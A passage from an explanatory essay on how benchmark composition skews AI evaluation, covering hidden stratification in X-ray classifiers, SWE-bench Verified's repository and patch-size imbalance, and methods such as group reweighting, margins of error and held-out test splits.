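Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in a system for detecting hip fractures. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall but only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total. Based on the published percentages, cervical fractures account for about 7 of the 12 that the system missed.

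Rare cases are not always the hardest, though. In a third dataset, MURA, the task was to tell normal X-rays of limbs from abnormal ones. Only 11% of the abnormal cases showed metal hardware, but the system identified these easily (an AUC of 0.98). It did worst on degenerative joint disease (0.76), the most common of the three labelled subgroups at 43%. The signs of this disease are subtle, and only 60% of such cases had originally been labelled abnormal. How often each kind of case appears in a test set therefore isn't enough by itself to show where a system will fail.

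In the X-ray cases, as in SRL, a large, easy group hides a small, difficult one. A part-of-speech tagger can separate nouns from verbs, but a radiologist had to label the drain-free cases before anyone could calculate a score for them. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still treats finding such groups as an open problem in medical imaging, since the groups on which a system fails often don't match the patient information that developers have.

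### SWE-bench Verified and its repositories

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems that people reported in real software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and has to write a patch (a change to the code) that passes tests the model can't see. All 500 problems come from just 12 projects, all written mainly in Python.

The tasks are spread very unevenly across repositories. *SWE-ABS* (2026) counts 231 tasks from the web framework Django, 75 from SymPy, 2 from seaborn and 1 from Flask. The five largest repositories supply 83% of the tasks. Every task counts equally, so a ten-point improvement on Django raises the total by 4.6 points, while solving the one Flask task raises it by 0.2. Selecting the 500 tasks from the original SWE-bench seems to have made the imbalance worse. Django supplied 850 of the original 2,294 tasks, or 37%,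 by Epoch AI's count, compared with 46% now.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, argue that the low diversity makes the benchmark a poor guide to how models handle unfamiliar code, because they have probably seen these projects in training. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) partly tests this with a benchmark of 1,319 newer tasks from 93 Python repositories, including 8 of the original 12. It runs the same agent, OpenHands with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on both benchmarks.

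| Tasks | Number | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 43.2 |
| New tasks, all | 1,319 | 19.3 |
| New tasks from SWE-bench repositories | 216 | 23.0 |
| New tasks from other repositories | 1,103 | 18.9 |

The agent's success rate fell by more than half on the new tasks. Most of that drop has little to do with which repositories the tasks came from, because the agent solved only 23.0% of the new tasks even in familiar repositories. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar repositories is 4.1 points, with a standard error of about 3.1, so it could be chance. It could also understate the effect of familiarity, because the unfamiliar projects are smaller on average (68,000 lines of code against 223,000) and the agent generally did better on small projects.

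Patch size is a more likely explanation. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that the median correct patch in SWE-bench Verified adds four lines and removes two, and that 429 of the 500 patches change a single file. Among the newer tasks, the median patch changes 24 lines in two files. The agent solved 48% of the newer tasks that needed fewer than five changed lines in one file. It solved under 10% of those that needed changes to three or more files, or to more than a hundred lines, and none that needed changes to seven or more files.

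Small repairs in SWE-bench Verified are therefore much like verbs in OntoNotes. They are the common, easy cases, and a model can score high overall while failing almost all large repairs. Here too, the selection process helped create the skew. Brand and Denain point out that the rules favoured small, isolated bugs and clear descriptions. Engineers estimated that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced programmer less than an hour.

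Repair size may not explain the whole drop from 43% to 23%, since the older tasks also had clearer descriptions on average and had been public for longer. In *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025) also had difficulty separating causes. They built one benchmark from 366 repositories and another from 44 software applications, and found that agents' success rates were up to 40% lower than on SWE-bench. But the new repairs involved two to four times as many files and lines, and the descriptions were less detailed, so the greater variety of projects can't explain the whole difference.

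Models have improved greatly since those experiments. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI announced that it would no longer report results on the benchmark. The reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) include flawed tasks, but not the mix of projects. Reviewers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 84%.

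OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. PropBank's published example sentences carry the same risk. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The page for Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluations is now labelled "Flawed".

The scoring rule is another weakness. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review patches that had passed the automated tests, and reported that many were not good enough to merge. A more balanced mix of repositories would not fix that, just as adding nouns to CoNLL-2009 would not stop its scorer from accepting "sell" for "buy".

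### Agent benchmarks and the jobs people do

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, studied a much larger collection of 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to the occupations and skills in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs, then compared the result with employment figures. In a check of 90 examples, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

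Most benchmark effort goes into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management supplies 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. They suggest that convenience explains the imbalance, because programming tasks are easy to specify and a program can check the answers. PropBank's annotators similarly began with verbs partly because verbs are easy to find.

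The study also shows that the number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to its coverage, as with rolesets. WebShop, a simulated online shop, has 12,251 tasks but touches only 8.7% of O\*NET's job families. GDPval has 220 tasks, written by professionals in various fields, and touches 47.8%.

Agents might do the neglected work well or badly, and the benchmarks would not show which. They might, for example, be as good at drafting contracts as at fixing code. Wang and colleagues found that agents' success in software engineering fell sharply as tasks became more complex, despite the attention that field receives. Agents coped better with complex design tasks. For most other kinds of work, the benchmarks had few or no complex tasks.

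The comparison with SRL is also looser here because nobody adds the 43 benchmarks into one score. A developer who wants to know about legal work can ignore the programming results. The skew affects what researchers choose to work on, and perhaps what the public believes agents can do, more than it distorts any particular score. Employment is only one possible target distribution, and a heavy emphasis on programming is right for a software company.

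### Rankings often survive a change of data

A benchmark can exaggerate how good systems are and still rank them correctly. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test images for the same categories of object. On one of the new test sets, each of the twelve leading models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points, and none moved more than one place in the ranking, even though their original scores were all within 1.5 points of one another.

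New photographs of the same categories are equivalent to new sentences from the same newspaper, the easiest kind of generalisation in SRL. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the broader claim that models with higher ImageNet scores also tend to do better on other image classification benchmarks, but warns that the scores themselves do not carry over reliably. It also cites Salaudeen and Hardt's argument that rankings are enough for tracking engineering progress.

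The GrAPES results partly agree with the Smatch scores. AMRBart led the other two parsers by nine points on Smatch, and it also had the highest average in all nine groups of GrAPES categories. The other two tied at 75 on Smatch, but one scored 32 and the other 18 on sentences with unfamiliar structures. The parser that scored 18 led by 48 to 32 in another group, which includes words that a sentence leaves out. One of the older parsers did better than AMRBart on unseen node labels (60% against 45%), presumably because it can copy a word straight from the sentence.

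Large leads therefore seem fairly reliable, but users can learn little from ties and narrow leads about how two systems compare on neglected cases. SRL fits this pattern. The two systems that tied on CoNLL-2009 differed on nouns and verbs, and a 2.8-point lead on fiction disappeared under a stricter scoring rule.

Even with a reliable ranking of parsers, someone deciding whether to use one at all needs to know how well it performs on the cases that matter. AMRBart, for example, was the best of three parsers but got every unseen sense wrong.

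### Do broadly trained models depend less on the mix?

A system that learns only from a benchmark's training set is likely to do badly on cases that are rare or missing in that set. CN-22, for example, trained on almost no adjectives and did badly on them. A model trained on far more varied data may not have this weakness. A skewed test set would still not measure the neglected cases, but there would be less reason to expect the model to do badly on them.

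The pneumothorax problem supports this argument most directly. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which Oakden-Rayner co-authored, tested a commercial system that detects 124 findings on chest X-rays. The system's AUC for simple pneumothorax, the less severe form, was 0.981 overall and 0.986 for patients without a drain. However, the company that sells the system funded the study and employed most of its authors, and the test images came from the same population as the training images.

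Which labels the training included may matter more than how broad it was. The training data for the 124 findings explicitly covered drains, so the system could learn to distinguish a drain from a pneumothorax. Of the four subgroups in the study, only patients who were not upright had no corresponding training label. Performance fell most for them, to 0.968. Seah and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence for thorough labelling, though they note that a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down. If the labels do explain the result, the remedy is more like adding noun data to CN-22's training set than training on everything.

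Language models have broader training than any X-ray system, but the evidence on them is less encouraging. Groschwitz and colleagues tested AMRBart on the Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. AMRBart linked the pronoun correctly in 32% of cases. They note that large language models had exceeded 95% on the original version of the test after further training. Yet *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* excludes language models from its comparison because they are substantially worse at AMR parsing. They may struggle partly with producing the required labels, as Llama3-8B did on SRL.

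Programming offers a test closer to ordinary use. SWE-bench Verified has tasks in Python but none in Go. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reports results on 60 tasks in each of several languages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 36% of the Python tasks but only 15% of the Go tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, solved 27% and 17%. Both are general-purpose models trained on many programming languages, yet they did considerably worse in the language that SWE-bench Verified omits. The Go tasks may be harder than the Python ones, which could explain part of the difference.

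## How can a benchmark be built and reported to predict performance in use?

A pooled OntoNotes score predicts reasonably well how a system will do on similar text. To predict its performance on other text, a researcher needs a score for each kind of predicate and an estimate of how common each kind will be in that text. The procedure has five steps.

1. Name the target distribution. For a hospital, it might be all the predicates in its clinical notes.
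2. List the groups that matter because they are common in the target, likely to be difficult, or costly to get wrong. In SRL, these include the three predicate types and the senses missing from the training data.
3. Count each group in the benchmark and in a sample of the target text.
4. Report a score for each group, with its number of test items and a margin of error.
5. Reweight the total so that each group counts as much as it would in the target.

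Recent guidance supports much of this. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), written for a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to state their purpose before choosing a test, acknowledge what the test leaves out and measure the components of an ability separately. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and makes similar recommendations. Of those benchmarks, 61.2% tested an ability with several components, and only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling to choose any of their items.

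In the third step, the result depends on what the researcher counts. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes a bridge with a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long span, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Counting each roleset once corresponds to the first average, and counting every occurrence corresponds to the second. Gans uses the bridge to argue that users meet a model's weak spots more often than an average suggests. In SRL, users can meet them less often than the average over rolesets suggests, because the difficult senses are often rare.

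### Three ways to combine group scores

macro average = sum of the group scores ÷ number of groups

worst-group score = the lowest group score

reweighted score = the sum, over all groups, of (target weight of the group × score of the group)

The target weights add up to 1. The reweighted score equals the macro average when the weights are equal, and the pooled F1 when they are the benchmark's own.

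The worst-group score is useful when a failure in any group would be serious, but it is sensitive to chance. If a system's true accuracy is 50% in each of ten groups, and each group has 96 test items, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 42% by chance. Inconsistent reference labels can also lower a group's score, which is a particular risk for nouns because human annotators agree less about them.

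Researchers can also reweight individual items. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) defines an item's ideal weight as its density in the target divided by its density in the labelled sample. If nouns are 10% of the benchmark's predicates and 36% of the target's, each noun counts 3.6 times and each verb about 0.7 times. To calculate F1, the researcher multiplies each predicate's counts of correct, reference and returned arguments by its weight, then uses the weighted totals. The method fails for any group missing from the benchmark, because that group's density in the sample is zero.

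### CN-22's predicted score on clinical notes

Nouns make up 36% of the annotated predicates in the SHARP clinical notes. Reweighting CN-22's role scores on OntoNotes to that share gives:

trained on verbs only: 0.64 × 84.7 + 0.36 × 16.4 = 60.1

trained on verbs and nouns: 0.64 × 84.7 + 0.36 × 76.1 = 81.6

| Training data | Published total | Macro average | Worst group | Reweighted to 36% nouns |
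|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs only | 80.2 | 50.6 | 16.4 | 60.1 |
| Nouns only | 16.2 | 42.0 | 11.2 | 33.4 |
| Verbs and nouns | 84.1 | 80.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 |

The published totals of the verbs-only and combined versions are 3.9 points apart, but the reweighted scores are 21.5 points apart.

This prediction depends on two assumptions. The first is that CN-22 would do as well on the verbs and nouns in clinical notes as on those in OntoNotes. It probably wouldn't, since medical nouns such as "ECG" are rare in news and conversation. If the combined version scored only 50 on clinical nouns, its total would be about 72.

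The second assumption is that a group's share of predicates equals its share of the role score's weight. In OntoNotes, a noun has only about 60% as many labelled arguments as a verb. If the same is true of clinical notes, nouns would have about 25% of the weight, and the two reweighted scores would be about 67.5 and 82.5. The combined version would then lead by 15 points instead of 21.5. Reweighting the argument counts would avoid this problem, but Orlando and colleagues published only the scores. The calculation also leaves out adjectives, which SHARP's annotators did not mark.

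A hospital could check the prediction by labelling a few hundred predicates from its own notes. If CN-22 scored far below 82 on them, at least one assumption would be wrong, and the separate verb and noun scores would help show which.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its system, BenchHub, combines 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks and labels each item by subject, skill and cultural context, so users can choose a mix that suits their application. Of 15 models, Qwen3-30B scored highest on a mix chosen for an English legal chatbot, while the larger Qwen3-Next-80B scored highest on a general mix. In 29.5% of model pairs, the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports.

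These results show that the mix affects which model a user would choose, but not that the custom mix leads to a better choice. Showing that would require testing the models on real legal conversations. BenchHub also uses a language model to assign the subject labels, and a check found that 87% were right, so some items will be in the wrong group.

### How many items does each group need?

A small group gives an uncertain score. If a system gets a proportion *p* of *n* independent items right, the 95% margin of error is approximately

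1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

At 50% accuracy, 96 items give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, 385 items give 5, and 1,000 give 3. Quadrupling the number of items halves the margin.

Challenge-SRL has 96 sentences for each predicate type. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that the set is small but argue that more sentences would hardly have changed their conclusion, because the differences they found are so large. That is fair for large differences such as CN-22's 32-point gap between verb and noun senses with VerbAtlas labels, which is far too large to be chance. But the 4.2-point gap between noun and adjective senses could easily be chance.

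The number of test items needed grows quickly as a test is divided into more groups. Three predicate types, familiar and unseen senses, and four genres make 24 groups. A 5-point margin of error for each group would require 9,240 items in total, so a benchmark designer has to decide which groups matter most.

Reweighting also makes the total score less certain if it gives more weight to a small group. Suppose a test has 900 verbs and 100 nouns, and a system gets half of each right. The pooled score has a margin of error of 3.1 points. Reweighting the score so that nouns count for 36% of it raises the margin to 4.1 points, about the same as for an ordinary sample of 570 items.

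The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. AMRBart got none of the 40 unseen senses in GrAPES right, so the formula gives a margin of zero. But a parser that gets 7% of such senses right on average would have about a 5% chance of missing all 40.

Evaluators also have to choose what the margin of error should cover. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) wrote guidance on this for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), titled *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST's summary of it, *New Report*, advises evaluators to distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider margin because a different selection of questions would give a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. Anyone using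 a score to predict performance needs the wider margin, and even that does not cover a change of genre.

Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In January 2026, NIST announced voluntary draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft also advises against generalising results beyond a benchmark's intended scope.

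### Margins of error for F1

The simple formula does not work for role scores because F1 is a ratio of counts rather than a proportion of items, and the arguments in a sentence are not independent. If a system misreads a predicate, it may get all of that predicate's arguments wrong.

A common solution is the bootstrap, which estimates how much a score would vary by resampling the test set. For SRL, a researcher can:

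1. Draw sentences at random from the test set, putting each one back, until the new sample has as many sentences as the original. Some sentences will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Add up the correct, reference and returned arguments in the new sample, and calculate F1 from the totals.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

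Resampling whole sentences keeps related arguments together. Challenge-SRL has 1,898 predicate-argument pairs in 288 sentences. For a score near 50, treating every pair as independent would give a margin of roughly 2 points. If all the pairs in a sentence were right or wrong together, the margin would be about 6. The true margin is probably between the two, and the bootstrap estimates it from the data. To compare two systems, the researcher should score both on the same resampled sentences and record the difference each time, because both systems will often do badly on the same sentences.

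*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) derives margins of error for F1 from a formula that accounts for related test items. In the paper's simulations, methods that ignored these relationships underestimated the uncertainty. The formula can also be applied to a small pilot test to estimate how many items a full test will need.

Sentences may also be related, for example if they come from the same article. *SOTA or Luck* (2026) examines this problem in SWE-bench, whose tasks come from a few software projects, and compares three methods of estimating the margin of error. The first resamples all the tasks together, which treats them as independent. The second resamples within each project, which keeps the mix of projects fixed. The third reweights all of a project's tasks together, and in some versions of SWE-bench it changed which models were in the leading group. But SWE-bench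 Verified has only 12 projects, too few for a reliable margin of error, and adding more tasks from the same 12 would not help much. An SRL benchmark with thousands of sentences from one newspaper has a similar weakness when used to predict performance on other newspapers.

### Test splits that hold out senses or word classes

A random split leaves few unseen senses in the test set. To test them, a designer can choose a set of rolesets, remove every label that uses them from the training data, and test only on those rolesets. The designer can test an unseen word class in the same way, for example by holding out all the adjectives.

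Doing both at once makes a failure hard to explain. A better design tests the four combinations separately:

| | Roleset in the training data | Roleset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Word class in the training data | A familiar verb sense in a new sentence | A verb sense with no training examples |
| Word class held out | "Afraid", after training on the verb "fear" | An adjective whose roleset has no training examples |

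Scores that are low only in the right-hand column would suggest that unfamiliar senses cause the errors, while scores that are low only in the bottom row would suggest that the word class does.

Removing labels from the training data can distort the results in two ways. It leaves less data to learn from, which could lower the score by itself, so the designer should also train a comparison system with the same number of labels removed at random. A system that has learned one sense of a word may also wrongly choose that sense when tested on the held-out one, as may have happened with PB-Unseen. Holding out every sense of the word avoids this, but the benchmark then tests unfamiliar words instead of unfamiliar senses of familiar words.

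The English Web Treebank and BOLT have enough labelled adjectives to run this experiment on ordinary text. Pradhan and colleagues split BOLT so that each part includes its sources and genres, and they suggest testing systems on OntoNotes and these two corpora together. But verbs are still 86% of the predicates in the three corpora combined, and adjectives only 2.5%, so a pooled score would still mostly reflect performance on verbs.

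Held-out splits are less conclusive for large language models. A designer can remove "afraid" from the labelled training data, but not from the text a company has already used to train its model. The test then measures whether the model can apply PropBank's labels to a word it has seen many times. That may be what a user needs, but the result does not show how well the model handles unfamiliar words.

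### What challenge sets can and cannot show

Challenge sets are an efficient way to study rare cases. Challenge-SRL contains 96 adjectival predicates. To collect that many from a random sample of the English Web Treebank, annotators would have to label about 1,700 predicates, and most of the adjectives would have common senses. A challenge set can show that a system fails on a certain kind of case, and whether a change helps.

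A challenge set can't show how often the case it tests occurs, so anyone who wants to know how much a weakness matters has to combine the challenge score with a count from the target text. CN-22's combined version scores 25.6 on the adjectives in PB-Examples, and adjectives are about 6% of the predicates in the English Web Treebank. If the system scored 84 on everything else, adjectives would account for about 22% of its total shortfall from a perfect score. This estimate is rough because dictionary examples differ from web text and adjectives may have fewer arguments.

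How designers choose the sentences can also make a comparison unfair. Suppose two systems each label 80% of items correctly and make unrelated mistakes. If a designer keeps only the items that the first system got wrong, the first system will score zero on the challenge set and the second will score about 80%, though they are equally good. Challenge-SRL avoids this because its sentences are a random sample of PB-Unseen.

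A low score on well-labelled sentences shows a real weakness. A high score on a small challenge set is weaker evidence, because developers may have adjusted the system to those sentences or the set may omit the hardest examples. Researchers should therefore report a challenge score alongside an ordinary benchmark score.

### Objections to reweighting and group scores

One objection is that there is no single real-world distribution. Newspapers and hospitals need different mixes, and the mix may also depend on the system. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) imagines two models that help users write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on only 30%. The new model's routine drafts are also better, so more of its users go on to try something difficult. Over two rounds, the new model's average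 success rate is 81.1%, against 86.7% for the old model, even though the new model is at least as good on both kinds of request.

Group scores solve much of this problem. They show that the new model is better at difficult requests and no worse at routine ones. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests along with results for each task. Users can then apply their own weights, and often they need only a rough idea of their mix. In the earlier example, system B beat A whenever nouns had more than 7.4% of the weight, so a hospital could choose B without knowing whether its figure was 25% or 36%. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a more general result for mixes of easy and hard questions. Two models are sure to rank in the same order on the benchmark and the target if the lead on the target is large enough, relative to how much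 the two mixes differ and how sharply the lead changes with difficulty.

Developers could also choose the groups after seeing the results. If a developer compares two equally good systems on 20 independent groups at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Online experiments have the same problem, and *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) describes one company's rules for reweighting their results. Analysts fix the group boundaries in advance, reject results if a group has fewer than 50 users, and report the raw figure beside the reweighted one. Benchmark designers could adopt the same rules, though a group of 50 items would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points at 50% accuracy.

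Researchers should still be allowed to add groups after seeing the results. The radiologist noticed the missing chest drains only after looking at a system's errors, and the problem was real. A researcher who finds a weak group this way should test the system on that group again with new data. Publishing each system's output for every item would let others check groups that nobody thought of at first.

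Labelling enough rare cases takes a lot of work, especially if annotators have to search for them. A margin of error of 5 points for adjectives requires about 385 adjectival predicates, which would mean labelling roughly 6,700 predicates in a random sample of web text. Annotators could instead label a random sample of the adjectives found by a part-of-speech tagger, rejecting those that are not predicates. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly uses automatic quality scores to help decide which items people should judge. Its controls suggest that the benefit comes from separating items that people judge differently. The designer must record how likely each item was to be chosen, or nobody will be able to reweight the results correctly.

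Equal weights may seem as arbitrary as the corpus's own, since they depend on how the designer divides the data into groups. If verbs and nouns are the only groups, nouns have half the weight in a macro average, but splitting nouns into familiar and unseen senses raises their weight to two thirds.

Sun and colleagues offer a limited defence of equal weights for cases where the target is unknown. Suppose one system is 15 points better on adjectives and no different on verbs or nouns, so its average lead over the three types is 5 points. A test with equal weights measures that lead whichever type has improved, while a test without adjectives measures no lead here. They prove that, over a range of difficulty, only equal weights guarantee a measured lead as large as the average lead. However, their average already weights every part of the range equally, so the proof will not persuade someone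 who rejects that assumption.

A more practical answer is to report results under several weightings. *NFTBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on tasks involving blockchain tokens, ranks models under three. The top three models are the same under all of them, but Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 falls from fourth to sixth under one. That weighting gives a sixth of the total to a group with only three tasks, so each task is worth more than 5 points. Readers can rely on the top three whichever of these weightings they prefer, but the order below them depends on the weighting, which readers may want to choose for themselves.
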